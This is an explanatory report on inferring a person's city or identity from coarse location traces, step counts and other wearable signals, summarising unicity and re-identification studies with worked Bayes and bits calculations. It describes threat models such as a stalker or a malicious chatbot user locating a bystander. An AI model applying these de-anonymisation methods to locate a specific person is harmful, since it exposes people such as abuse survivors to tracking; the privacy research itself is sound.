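# Inferring a person's city from coarse movement data and other incidental signals: what the research shows and what it implies for AI models

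## What does it mean to locate someone from data without locations?

Location inference means working out where a person is, or lives, from data that do not state it. Two bodies of research bear on it. Mobility researchers study records of movement, such as the list of antennas a phone has connected to, and measure how few entries are enough to single out one person. Phone-sensor researchers try to reconstruct a route from readings that contain no place at all, such as acceleration, air pressure or power use. Both lines of work relied on purpose-built software and specialist skill. With general-purpose AI models, anyone can attempt location inference by pasting a file into a chatbot and asking.

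Suppose a user gives an AI assistant three months of smartwatch records, with daily step counts, sleep and wake times, and flights of stairs climbed, and asks whether it could tell where they live. The file contains no coordinates, addresses or town names. Whether it still narrows down the city depends on details that most users would never check, such as which time zone the watch used to record sleep times.

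### Singling out, re-identifying, localising

Singling out a record means finding that only one record in a dataset fits some known facts. Re-identification means linking an unnamed record to a named person. Localisation means working out where a person is or was, in this report usually which city. An invented table, like one a fitness company might publish after deleting the names, shows how much the three can differ.

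| Record | Steps, Monday | Steps, Tuesday | Altitude of bedroom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 11,204 | 3,871 | 2,250 m |
| B | 6,518 | 7,040 | 2,250 m |
| C | 9,377 | 12,655 | 2,250 m |
| D | 2,946 | 5,102 | 2,250 m |

Monday's step counts alone single out all four records, but they give no clue to the city, since people walk 11,204 steps in a day everywhere. Suppose a woman posts a screenshot of her Monday total on a running forum under her own name. Anyone who has both the screenshot and the table can attach her name to record A without learning where she lives. The altitude is the same in every row, so it can't single anyone out, but it narrows down the city, because Mexico City and Sanaa are among the few large cities near 2,250 metres.

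An attacker who succeeds at one task can still use the result to accomplish another, but needs an outside source to do it. Someone who has the woman's name can look for her city on a public profile. An attacker can also go from a location to a name. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (Primault, Boutet and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which the researcher John Krumm estimated drivers' home addresses from two months of movement data, then looked the addresses up in the white pages. This gave the right name for 9 of 172 drivers.

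Published results on activity data also show that recognising a person is different from locating them. In *You Are How You Walk*, Surma, Rahman and colleagues (2023) took step counts in 15-second intervals from about 1,000 people who wore a thigh sensor for a week. They trained software to judge whether two different days came from the same person, and it reached an AUC of 0.78, meaning that it ranked a same-person pair above a different-person pair 78% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Every participant lived in the same middle-sized German city, so the study could not test localisation or show whether step counts differ between cities.

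*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to the watch user's case because it also covers daily totals. The researchers trained on Monday-to-Wednesday activity readings from 4,720 American adults, then tried to match each person's Thursday and Friday readings to the right record. Using activity in 20-minute blocks, they matched about 6% of people. Using daily totals, they matched 0.23%, or roughly 11 people, compared with one expected by chance. The 95% match rate that attracts attention in this paper also relied on six demographic facts, such as age, income and country of birth, which alone matched 81%.

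European regulators draw a similar distinction. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) set out three risks that an anonymous dataset must withstand: singling out, linkability (connecting two records about the same person or group) and inference (deducing one attribute from others with significant probability). Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, kept this structure in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft was open for public comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The legal categories do not exactly match the tasks discussed here. Linkage is one way to re-identify someone, and localisation is one kind of inference, as is guessing salary or health. In one of the board's examples, an app holds nameless 24-hour tracks, and a user's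 presence in one building every night and another every working day reveals where they live and work. This is the easiest kind of localisation because the data already contains the user's positions.

### Data that contain a place and data that never did

A trace is the time-ordered record of one person's places or movements. Each entry, called a spatio-temporal point, pairs a place with a time, such as "near this antenna between 9 and 10 on Tuesday". A coarse trace might record an antenna's area instead of a street corner, and an hour instead of a second. Even at this resolution, four random points are enough to single out almost anyone among 1.5 million people. Coarsening also doesn't hide the city, since an antenna area in Lyon is still in Lyon, so the open question for coarse location data is whose trace it is.

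The watch user's file is different because it never contained a place. Steps per day, distance travelled and hours spent at home are derived signals, which are summaries computed from movement or sensor data. Some derived signals are computed from exact positions but don't include them. For example, software may compute "12 kilometres today" from satellite fixes, but the total would be the same in Oslo or Lima.

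A signal can help locate someone if it is place-dependent, meaning that its value differs between places, as altitude, time zone and sunrise time do. Whether sleep times are place-dependent depends on how the device stores them. If a watch records them in local time, 23:30 looks the same in Lima and Oslo. If it records them in Universal Time, the Lima user falls asleep at 04:30, which suggests a band of longitudes (or a night-shift worker somewhere else). Na and colleagues had only local times, and they suspected that putting everyone on a common clock would have made their matching harder, but it would probably help an attacker trying to locate someone. Stair counts are weaker evidence. Many devices count floors from changes in air pressure, so a walk up a steep street can register as stairs, and living in a hilly city may slightly raise the total.

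Security researchers call a reading a side channel when someone uses it to learn what its designers never meant it to disclose. For example, battery use is a side channel when an attacker reconstructs a route from it.

A place-dependent signal can locate someone only when combined with reference data, such as maps, weather records, timetables or labelled examples that tie readings to places. An altitude of 2,250 metres, for example, locates nobody without a list of city altitudes. *SoK* (Laouar, Lachat and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how geolocation systems work, includes the same dependence in its definitions: a phone that picks up nearby Wi-Fi stations has "location evidence", but it needs a database of the stations' locations to get a position. Its term for such a database is auxiliary data. Here, auxiliary information instead means what an attacker already knows from elsewhere and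 compares with the data, like the screenshot on the running forum.

Privacy researchers usually assume a well-equipped attacker. Primault and colleagues assume one with road maps, public transport timetables, databases of what each place is used for, and records of each person's past movements. A language model has learned some background knowledge of this kind from its training text, such as city altitudes and time zones. It is much less likely to have learned how many flights of stairs people climb in Lisbon, because few people have published such figures.

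### Bayes' rule for cities

Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine a reading with what one knew beforehand:

P(city | data) = P(city) × P(data | city) ÷ P(data)

P(city) is the base rate, or how likely each city is before anyone looks at the data. It can be estimated, for example, from the city's share of an app's users. P(data | city) is the probability of seeing these readings from someone who lives in that city. P(data) is the same for every city and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

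A hypothetical app has 50% of its users in Copenhagen, 30% in Madrid and 20% in Lisbon. One user averages 30 flights of stairs a day. Suppose that, in reference data, 2% of users in flat Copenhagen climb that many, compared with 5% in Madrid and 20% in Lisbon. Multiplying each city's share of users by its percentage of such climbers gives 0.010, 0.015 and 0.040. Dividing each by their sum, 0.065, gives probabilities of 15% for Copenhagen, 23% for Madrid and 62% for Lisbon. Lisbon was the least likely city before the stair count was considered and is now the most likely, but guessing Lisbon would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

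If the three percentages had been equal, the calculation would have returned the base rates unchanged. A correct answer therefore doesn't by itself show that a model learned anything from the file, since a model that always names the largest city will sometimes be right. For an inference to count against a dataset, the EDPB similarly requires that it rely on the data themselves and that the resulting belief differ significantly from what general knowledge about the population would support.

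The number of candidate cities matters just as much. In a closed-set test, the answer must come from a short, known list of places. Suppose a reading is ten times as likely in the true city as in any other. With ten equally likely cities, the reading raises the probability of the true one from 10% to about 53%. With 1,000, it raises it from 0.1% to about 1%. A method can therefore score impressively on a list of ten and still be nearly useless for the open question that the watch user asked.

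### Counting in bits

Evidence about who someone is can be compared by measuring it in bits, the usual scale. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains that learning a fact true of a share p of people yields −log₂ p bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so singling out one person among 1.5 million takes about 20.5 bits, and one among 8 billion takes about 33. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely cities takes about 10 bits, and one of ten takes about 3.3.

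A random person is more likely to live in some cities than in others. By EFF's calculation, using 2007 population figures, learning that someone lives in Moscow gives 9.30 bits of identifying information, while learning that they live in a Louisville ZIP code with 452 residents gives 23.81. An attacker therefore needs far less evidence to place a random person in a huge city than in a small district.

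Bits of information from separate facts add up only if the facts are independent. EFF gives the example of a birthday (8.51 bits) and a star sign (3.58 bits), which together provide only 8.51 bits because the birthday determines the sign. Health files are full of such overlaps. Steps, distance walked and calories burned measure nearly the same thing, so adding their bits together would badly overstate how much information the file provides.

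The number of bits that data provide depends on the question, and mixing up questions causes much of the confusion about data like the watch user's. Suppose the chance of anyone producing exactly that three-month sequence of steps is one in a trillion. The sequence then provides about 40 bits about the person, more than enough to single out one record among 8 billion. But if the chance is one in a trillion in every city, the sequence provides zero bits about the city. A rare sequence can single someone out, but it helps locate them only if its probability varies between places.

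The idea that a few data points can jointly identify a person, even if none is unique to them, goes back at least 60 years, according to Narayanan and Shmatikov's *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (2019), which looks back on their 2008 work. Some advocates went further and concluded that almost any information might identify someone. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, attacked that step in *33 bits nonsense* (2011) but did not dispute the arithmetic. Its objection has some force here, because a total in bits is of little use without knowing what the bits are about, and the usual totals count the wrong thing for inferring a city.

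### Who would do the inferring, and why a city matters

Laouar and colleagues sort attackers by their relation to the person: software or people with direct access to the device, service providers the person trusts, and outsiders. For health and motion data, four parties matter in practice, and they differ greatly in what they start with.

The maker of a fitness app can often request the phone's location or estimate it from the connection's internet address. An assistant's provider also sees that address, so it could guess most users' cities without the step counts. Step counts would matter mainly for people who hide their address behind a relay. But the provider may keep the file for a long time. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, report that in September 2025 Anthropic extended storage of consumer chats from 30 days to five years for users who do not opt out of training. They also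 expect wearables to feed continuous streams of intimate data into AI systems.

A data buyer is in a weaker position, with a file but no connection to the device. But buyers sometimes have auxiliary information. Na and colleagues imagine an employer that has names and activity readings from its wellness programme and then receives "de-identified" health records from a care organisation. The employer already knows where its staff live and would be looking for their medical histories.

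The remaining party is a user who questions a model about someone else. Mireshghallah and Li describe the victim as a bystander, the user as malicious and the model as an "inference engine". The user needs almost no skill. They also found that only 5.8% of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences dealt with inferring people's attributes in this way. The EDPB expects AI agents to further cut the time and cost of re-identification, including the work of gathering scattered public sources.

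Companies mostly use a person's city to build a profile of them. Primault and colleagues describe a tool called FindYou that combined people's location histories with US census data to predict their home, age, income and ethnicity. Knowing only the city allows similar but cruder guesses.

A city supplies perhaps ten of the 33 bits needed to identify a stranger, but a violent former partner already knows the person's name, face and habits, and may lack only the city. The same may be true of a government looking for a dissident abroad. If the former partner still has the login to a shared fitness account, they can see the same kinds of data as in the watch user's file: steps, sleep times and stairs. A guess with a 62% chance of being right would fail most scientific standards, but it is good enough for someone willing to travel to Lisbon and look for them.

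## How unique are coarse location traces?

Suppose an attacker knows that someone was near the railway station at 8:00 and near the harbour at 13:00, and has a file of anonymous traces from that day. If only one trace in the file contains both points, it belongs to that person, and the attacker can read the rest of their day from it. Unicity measures how often this works, as the share of people whose trace is the only one in the dataset that contains p points drawn at random from it.

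### Unicity in a town of five

An invented phone company has five customers and logs the antenna nearest to each of them three times a day.

| Customer | 8:00 | 13:00 | 19:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Station | Harbour | Park |
| Ben | Station | Harbour | Hill |
| Chloe | Station | University | Park |
| Dev | Hill | Harbour | Park |
| Eva | Hill | University | Hill |

To estimate unicity for two points, a researcher picks a customer, draws two points at random from that customer's trace, counts the traces that contain both, and repeats this many times. The estimate is the share of draws in which the count is one. For Ben's 8:00 and 13:00 points, the count is two, because Ana was also at Station at 8:00 and Harbour at 13:00. For his 8:00 and 19:00 points, the count is one, because nobody else was at Station at 8:00 and Hill at 19:00.

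Each of the five customers has three pairs of points, which makes 15 pairs to check. Ben, Chloe and Dev each have two pairs that are unique to them, Eva has three and Ana has none, so unicity with two known points is 9 out of 15, or 60%. One known point is never enough to single anyone out. Knowing all three points singles out every customer, including Ana, because nobody else shares all three of hers.

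Suppose the company makes its data coarser by merging Harbour and University into one area. Everyone is in that area at 13:00, so the midday point no longer helps tell people apart. Unicity falls from 60% to 20% with two points and from 100% to 60% with three, because Ana and Chloe now have identical traces.

Real datasets are too big to test every combination. Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues (2018), in *There goes Wally*, had one day of network records from more than 30 million customers of a European phone company, and checking each customer against every other would have taken over 10¹⁵ comparisons. They instead drew points from 30,000 randomly chosen customers and checked each draw against the full set. With that many draws, chance alone moves a result near 95% by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

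### Four points among 1.5 million people

The best-known measurement comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013), which used fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave places only as the nearest antenna and times only to the hour. Four random points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Two points were enough for about half, according to the survey *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues, 2019).

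De Montjoye and colleagues then coarsened the data step by step, in space and in time, and looked for a formula that links unicity to resolution and to how much the attacker knows. They found that unicity decays approximately as the 1/10 power of resolution:

unicity after coarsening ≈ unicity before × r^(−1/10)

where r is how many times coarser the data have become. Data ten times coarser keep 10^(−0.1), or about 79%, of their unicity, so 95% becomes roughly 75%. Halving unicity takes data 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times coarser. An attacker can also make up for some of the lost detail by learning another point or two.

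Counting bits, as in the previous section, helps explain why the decay is so slow. In the data of Pyrgelis and colleagues, one point (a 200-metre square and a five-minute slot) typically left about one trace in 100,000, or about 17 bits. Singling out one person among 30 million takes about 25 bits. A second point cut the remaining candidates by another factor of 100, or about 7 bits. It added less because people who are near each other at 9:00 tend to be near each other at 9:30. Making every place ten times larger lets in roughly ten times as many people per point, so each point provides about 3.3 fewer bits. People whose points provided enough extra bits to cover this loss stay unique.

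People who move around more tend to be easier to single out. Pyrgelis and colleagues found that customers whom three points always singled out had visited about 17 places in the day and ranged over about 550 square kilometres. Customers whom three points almost never singled out had visited about 5.5 places and ranged over 87 square kilometres. Coarsening the data therefore probably hides the least mobile people first and the others only gradually.

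The 1/10 exponent describes one country's call records, though, and it doesn't carry over well to other data. When Pyrgelis and colleagues widened their time slots from five minutes to an hour, uniqueness for four points fell from 95% to 35%, while the formula would have predicted about 74%. One likely reason is that the 2013 data were much sparser. A call record exists only when somebody calls or texts, and calls and texts made up only about 1% of the network events in the Pyrgelis data. Two people who spend the same hour at the same antenna match in call records only if both called or texted during that hour. So part of the 95% in the 2013 study probably reflects how seldom people call or text.

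### How coarse is coarse enough?

Pyrgelis and colleagues varied both the size of the grid squares and the length of the time slots:

| Grid square | Time slot | Known points | Traces singled out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 km | 5 min | 4 | 95% |
| 1 km | 5 min | 4 | 92% |
| 5 km | 5 min | 8 | over 90% |
| 25 km | 5 min | 10 | 64% |
| 125 km | 5 min | 10 | 25% |
| 0.2 km | 60 min | 10 | 81% |
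| 125 km | 60 min | 10 | 1% |

Coarsening location data from 0.2 to 1 km adds almost no privacy. At 5 km, which the researchers treat as the size of a city, an attacker needs twice as many points but still singles out a person nine times out of ten. Even with 25-km squares, large enough to cover a city and its suburbs, an attacker with ten points can single out most people.

Much of the 25% unicity that remains at 125 km probably comes from timing, since squares that large reveal very little about where anyone is. A trace contains a point only for the slots in which the phone used the network, so ten exact five-minute slots can single out a phone even if it never leaves its square. The last row of the table fits this explanation, because unicity nearly disappears once the slots are an hour long.

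### Home, work and one more place

An attacker such as a colleague or neighbour is more likely to know where somebody lives and works, without specific times, and will rarely know random points from their trace. Hui Zang and Jean Bolot (2011) tested how identifying this kind of knowledge is, using call records from 25 million people across the United States. They ranked each person's places by how often they appeared and counted how many people shared the same top two or top three.

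In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2015) compare those U.S. results with their own from 4.57 million phone users in Shenzhen. Among people who made or received at least one call a day, the two most-visited places were enough to single out 15% in the United States and 17% in Shenzhen. The top three places singled out 50% and 49%, and the most-visited place alone singled out almost nobody. With two places, the figures for U.S. cities ranged from 10% in Kansas City to 30% in San Francisco.

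The remaining people were more exposed than these percentages suggest. The typical frequent caller in the United States shared the same top two locations with only eight others, and an attacker who knew the person's age or sex could often identify them among the nine.

The size of the area also matters for home and work locations. Golle and Partridge, in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, calculated how many American workers share the same pair. For the median worker, the number was one (only themselves) when both places were known to the census block, 21 when known to the census tract, and 34,980 when known to the county. A county protects anonymity better here than the 25-km square did for Pyrgelis and colleagues because a home and workplace give only two points, with no times.

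Yin and colleagues also repeated the 2013 test with random points. Four points singled out about 75% of Shenzhen users, compared with 95% in the 2013 study, and adding more points never raised the share much above 80%. De Montjoye and colleagues had expected their result to hold in denser places, because operators put up more antennas where more people live. The Shenzhen result suggests that the extra antennas don't fully compensate for the extra people. Phone habits may matter too, since only 37% of the Shenzhen users were frequent callers, against 80% in the American data. Coarsening the data by merging antennas into squares 2.8 km wide, with about twelve in each, cut the share from 75% to 40%, while the 1/10 power would suggest a drop to about 58%.

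### Does a bigger crowd hide people?

A location trace that is unique in a sample of one million people may not be unique in a country of 60 million, where far more people could share it. Khaled El Emam, a specialist in anonymising health data, used this point in 2015 to criticise *Unique in the shopping mall*, in which de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues had found that four purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million credit-card holders. In *On Re-identification: Not Really Unique in the Shopping Mall*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, El Emam argued that those people were probably a 5% sample of some 22 million cardholders. He simulated such a population and concluded that 90% of the sample could look unique even if less than 1% of the population was.

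His simulated population contained only two kinds of people: those with a unique trace, and those with exactly one double. That makes the arithmetic easy to reproduce. Let a be the unique share of the population and s the share of the population that is in the sample. Unique people always look unique in the sample. People with a double look unique unless the double is in the sample too, which happens with probability s. The unicity u of the sample is then

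u = 1 − s(1 − a), which gives a = 1 − (1 − u)/s

For the credit card data, u = 0.90 and s = 0.05, which gives an impossible value of a = −1. The method therefore returned the lowest figure it could. Even a population made up entirely of pairs would appear 95% unique in a 5% sample, so the observed 90% doesn't fit a population of only singles and pairs.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, proved that this method always gives the lowest estimate of uniqueness compatible with the sample. Someone whose trace matches one other person's looks non-unique in a 5% sample about 5% of the time, and someone whose trace matches two other people's does so about 10% of the time. Each percentage point of overlap in the sample could therefore correspond to 20 points of the population in matching pairs, but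 only about 10 points in matching triples. Assuming that all overlap comes from pairs gives the highest estimate of overlap in the population, and so the lowest estimate of uniqueness.

They also tested El Emam's method on their own phone records, where they could check the result. Two points singled out 86% of a sample of 200,000 people. From this, the method estimates that two points would single out 30% of a million people (1 − 0.14/0.2 = 0.30), but the measured figure was about 70%.

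El Emam's basic point still holds, because a person who is unique in a sample may not be unique in the population. If everybody in a country shared a trace with exactly two other people, about 90% of the people in a 5% sample would also appear unique. A single number from one sample can't settle the matter, so we need to measure how fast unicity falls as the dataset grows.

#### Measuring and extending the curve

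Farzanehfar and colleagues used three months of call records from a million people, with times recorded to the hour and places to about one square kilometre. They measured unicity, the share of people uniquely identified by a given number of points, in random subsets of increasing size. With three points, unicity fell from 0.98 among 100,000 people to 0.93 among a million. With four points, it was still 0.98 among a million.

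To go beyond a million they built a simulation, which creates each artificial person in a few steps:

- It picks ten neighbouring antennas on the real antenna map, since most people move within a small area.
- It draws how many records the person has from the observed spread of phone activity.
- It gives each record an hour, following the weekly rhythm of calls, and one of the ten antennas, with a few favourites getting most of the visits.

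Unicity in the simulated crowds closely matched the measured values up to a million people. At 60 million people, the simulation gave a unicity of 93% for four points. The antenna map was essential. When the researchers scattered each person's places at random over the whole country, the simulation overstated unicity, because real neighbours share antennas.

Phone use and movement differ between countries, so they also ran 63 versions with altered distributions of activity and of favourite places. With four points and 20 million people, the share of people who were unique averaged 88% and ranged from 43% to 100%. With two points, the lowest share was 7%. The four-point low of 43% is well below 93% but also well above El Emam's 1%.

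The lower bound follows from the shape of the unicity curve and doesn't depend on the simulation. Suppose a person's known points would also appear in a random stranger's trace with probability q. The chance that none of the other N − 1 people matches is (1 − q)^(N−1), which falls more and more slowly as N grows. Unicity is an average of such curves, so it is also convex, meaning that its rate of decline never increases as N grows. Extending its current slope as a straight line therefore gives a value that the true curve can't go below. The published bounds imply that four-point unicity was falling by about 0.0129 per extra million people when the dataset reached one million. With another 59 million people, unicity would be at least 0.98 − 59 × 0.0129, or about 0.22, which is the 22% bound for a dataset of 60 million. With five points the bound is 87%.

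Some of the printed figures are hard to reconcile. The simulation's four-point value for 20 million people is 0.99, higher than the 0.98 measured at one million, even though unicity can only fall as more people are added. No straight line starting at 0.98 or above passes through both five-point bounds, 0.9 at 20 million and 0.87 at 60 million. The main conclusion doesn't depend on these values, but the modelled percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

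A bigger limitation is that the bound applies only to the population that produced the curve. It assumes that new people resemble the old ones, live in the same geography and move independently of each other, which couples and colleagues don't. The same line gives a floor of about 93% at 4.57 million people, the size of the Shenzhen dataset, but Yin and colleagues measured 75% there. Size alone evidently doesn't make a location dataset safe, but the exact unicity has to be measured in each place.

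### One map and one clock

Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) made the most recent large measurement in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, using a public release of 75 days of traces from 100,000 people in Japan, divided into grid squares and half-hour slots. One point singled out about 13% of people, two points about 97%, and three nearly everyone. Home and workplace together were unique for about 68%, and adding one more frequent place raised this to 91%. The figures are high partly because the dataset covers only 100,000 people.

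The publishers of that dataset tried to prevent comparisons with outside information by numbering the days instead of dating them and giving positions relative to an undisclosed origin. Mishra and colleagues had to recover the location and dates before they could match outside knowledge, such as "at the exhibition centre on Saturday", to anything in the file. They compared the density of the traces with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying eight flips and rotations of the grid, and Nagoya fitted best. They then found five weekdays, including a Tuesday, on which people behaved as if they were off work. 15 September 2019 was the only start date between 2015 and 2024 that matched all five to Japanese public holidays. With that start date, a collapse in activity on day 27 fell on the date when Typhoon Hagibis struck.

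This is a real case of localisation, but it located a crowd rather than one person. It worked because the file still contained the relative positions of 100,000 people, whose combined movements revealed the outline of a city.

Unicity studies normally draw the attacker's points from the dataset itself. Rossi, Walker and Musolesi (2015) pointed this out about the 2013 test in *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data*. Fiore and colleagues call it the attacker's best case and unlikely in practice. An attacker who knows a point from a photograph may find that the person's phone logged nothing in that hour, or that it had connected to a different antenna. Attempts to link separately collected datasets therefore succeed less often than unicity figures suggest.

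Tests of uniqueness assume that the known points and the records cover the same area and dates. This matters for inferring a city because anyone who can compare the two already knows the country, and usually the city. All 4.57 million phone users in the study by Yin and colleagues were in Shenzhen, so the points that singled out most of them gave no information about their city that wasn't in the dataset's description.

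## Are movement patterns still unique once the places are removed?

Looking someone up by "station at 8:00, harbour at 13:00" works only if every trace uses the same names for places. A publisher can prevent it by replacing each place with a random code and drawing new codes for every person. The station might then be place 417 in Ana's trace and place 88 in Ben's, so an attacker can't tell that they are the same place. Each trace shows only the pattern of one person's moves between unnamed places. Device Analyzer, a research project that has collected phone records from more than 30,000 volunteers around the world, treats antenna identifiers this way.

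### Places as dots, moves as arrows

*Quantifying Privacy Loss of Human Mobility Graph Topology* (Manousakas, Mascolo and colleagues, 2018) tested whether that pattern is enough to single people out. The researchers took the 1,500 Device Analyzer handsets with the most location data, which covered 430 days on average, and kept the order of visits but not the times. They turned each record into a graph, with a dot for every antenna where the phone stayed for at least 15 minutes and an arrow from one dot to another if the phone had made that move at least once.

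Since the codes mean nothing outside one person's record, an attacker can compare only the shapes of the graphs. Two graphs have the same shape, or are isomorphic, if renaming the dots of one can turn it into the other. Suppose Ana goes from home to the office, to the gym and back home, while Ben goes from home to a school, to the supermarket and back home. Both graphs are one-way triangles, so they are isomorphic. If Ben sometimes goes straight home from the school, his graph gains an arrow and no longer matches Ana's.

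The number of possible graphs grows very fast as places are added. Five places allow 9,608 different graphs with arrows showing the direction of moves, more than the 1,500 handsets. Real graphs need more than five places to become unique, because many people share simple patterns such as commuting back and forth. With each person's ten most visited places, 93% of the handsets had a unique graph, or about 60% without direction. All 1,500 graphs were unique with 15 places, or with 19 without direction.

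These percentages come from a small number of unusually well-recorded phones. Unicity falls as a dataset grows, and Manousakas and colleagues did not measure how fast it falls for graphs. Their count of possible shapes gives only an upper limit on how many people could have different graphs. With eight places, there are enough shapes for everyone on Earth to have a different one, if people were spread evenly across them.

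### Recognising the same person later

A unique graph helps an attacker only if the person's next graph resembles it. To test this, the researchers cut each record in two at a random point, treated the earlier part as named and the later part as anonymous, and tried to pair them up. One trip to a new dentist adds an arrow and breaks an exact match, so they needed to measure how similar two graphs are.

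The measure that worked best sorts each person's places into three classes, from most to least visited, and drops the 40% of arrows that the person used least. Software then finds the shortest path between every two places and records the classes of its start and end and the number of moves. This turns each graph into a list of counts, such as "12 two-move paths from a frequent place to a rare one".

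To compare two lists, the software multiplies the matching counts, adds up the products and divides by each list's length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared counts. If one graph has four one-move paths and two two-move paths, and another has two and four, their similarity is (4×2 + 2×4) ÷ (√20 × √20) = 0.8. Lists whose counts are in the same proportions score 1. The best version also gave partial credit for similar but not identical paths.

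For 10% of people, their own earlier graph ranked among the ten most similar of the 1,500, compared with 0.7% by chance. For 80%, it ranked among the 200 most similar, compared with 13% by chance. Its average rank was 140th, compared with 750th for random ordering.

The researchers also considered an attacker who gives each candidate a probability inversely proportional to its rank. For the median person, this attacker gave the right identity 3.52 times the probability it would have under blind guessing. Blind guessing gives a 1 in 1,500 chance, so the attacker's probability was about 0.23%, which corresponds to ranking the right person about 54th. Even a correct match in first place would get only about 13% under this rule. The median gain is about 1.8 of the 10.6 bits needed to pick one person out of 1,500.

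The gap between 93% and 0.23% comes mostly from change over time. A year of movement produces a very distinctive graph, but much of what makes it distinctive doesn't recur. The test also made the attacker's task easier in one respect, because everyone in the anonymous set was guaranteed to be in the named set.

### Steps and other activity readings

Wearables often record no places, not even coded ones. Surma and colleagues tested whether different days of step counts could be linked to the same person. They took the 21 pairs of days in each participant's week and mixed them with an equal number of pairs from different people. Measuring the distance between two days' counts performed poorly. Their best result, an AUC of 0.78, came from a neural network that learned which differences between days matter. Its input was how often a person walked at each speed in each three-hour window. The networks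 did worse as the time windows widened.

At that score, the right person among 1,000 candidates would typically rank behind about 220 strangers, or 22%. With the movement graphs, only about 9% of strangers rank ahead, but those graphs summarise months of data rather than single days.

The same study tested how well software could infer personal attributes from a week of steps. Software separated people under 55 from older people, and men from women, each with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC for education was only 0.65, and much of that probably reflects age, because software trained to recognise age predicted education almost as well (0.64). Some early scores were higher, including 0.87 for sex, but those came from a single split of the data into training and test groups, while the lower figures are averages over five splits.

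How finely a device divides the day strongly affects how easily people can be recognised from its data. Na and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*) repeated their matching with longer and longer blocks of time, in two rounds of a national health survey. The table gives the share of adults they matched using activity readings but no demographic data. Random guessing would match about 0.02%.

| Length of block | 2003–2004 survey | 2005–2006 survey |
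| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| 1 hour | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| 2 hours | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| 4 hours | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 8 hours | 0.74% | 0.55% |
| 24 hours | 0.23% | 0.08% |

Hourly readings identify people about as well as 20-minute readings, while daily totals identify almost nobody. The 0.08% in the last row is about four people out of 4,765. All of these figures come from a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A simpler linear method matched practically no one at any resolution. Adding just age and sex to the 20-minute readings helped far more, raising the matches to 32%.

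The watch user's file has only daily totals, the weakest form of the data, but it has about 90 of them. The software in this study learned from three days per person. Ninety totals will be more distinctive than three, though the study can't show by how much.

Raw sensor signals identify people far better than any of these summaries. In *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025) used wrist recordings of 15,000 Americans, sampled 80 times a second for up to a week. They found the stretches of walking and turned each person's signal into an image of how acceleration at one moment relates to acceleration shortly before. Their best model placed the right person in the top 1% of candidates, a shortlist of 150, 96% of the time.

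The review *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) concludes that small fragments of wearable data are enough for high accuracy. That fits gait recordings, but the table above shows that it doesn't extend to a few daily step totals.

### Three summaries that health studies use

Health researchers often reduce location data to a few numbers per person or per day. *Using smartphones and wearable devices to monitor behavioural changes during COVID-19* (Sun, Folarin and colleagues, 2020) computed nine daily measures for 1,062 people in five European countries, including time at home, greatest distance from home, steps and bedtime. Each measure has a simple definition, and a file of them looks anonymous.

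The radius of gyration describes how far a person's places typically lie from the centre of their movements. Pintér and Felde (2022), in *Awakening City*, a study of phone records from Budapest, give the usual formula:

r_g = √( (1/N) × Σ nᵢ (rᵢ − r_cm)² )

Here rᵢ is the position of place i, nᵢ is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits, and r_cm is the average position over all visits. Suppose a woman's phone logs her six times at home, three times at an office 8 km to the east and once at a gym 6 km to the north. The average position is 2.4 km east and 0.6 km north of her home, and the formula gives a radius of 4.1 km.

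Location entropy describes how evenly she divides her activity among places:

E = − Σ p(l) log p(l) ÷ log N

where p(l) is the share of her records at place l. It is 0 for someone who never leaves one place and rises as the visits spread out. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% over ten records give 0.39.

Time at home is the simplest:

H = time near home ÷ time observed

Researchers differ in how they define home and measure time spent there. Wu, Fritz and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Post COVID-19 Outbreak Intradaily Mobility Pattern Change in College Students*, defined home as the place where a student spent the most time between midnight and 6:00. Sun and colleagues counted the time within 200 metres of home between 8:00 and 23:00, without dividing by the time observed. If each of the woman's ten records stands for an hour, her H is 60%.

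If all her places moved from Lyon to Osaka, with the distances between them kept the same, every position rᵢ would shift by the same amount, and so would the average r_cm. Each difference rᵢ − r_cm would be unchanged, so the radius would still be 4.1 km. The formula for entropy contains no positions, and time at home depends only on distances from home. The shape of her movement graph would also stay the same. All these summaries are invariant, meaning that relocating the whole trace doesn't change them.

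### Why a unique summary need not reveal the city

Let c be the city, x the pattern of someone's movements apart from where on Earth they happen, and s the summary computed from x. The summary depends on x alone, so its probability in a given city is the total probability of all the patterns that produce it:

P(s | c) = Σ P(x | c), over every pattern x whose summary is s

Suppose that each pattern is equally common in every city, so that P(x | c) = P(x). The sum is then the same for every city, and P(s | c) = P(s). Putting this into Bayes' rule gives

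P(c | s) = P(c) × P(s) ÷ P(s) = P(c)

Seeing the summary does not change the probability of any city, however rare the summary is, because P(s) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

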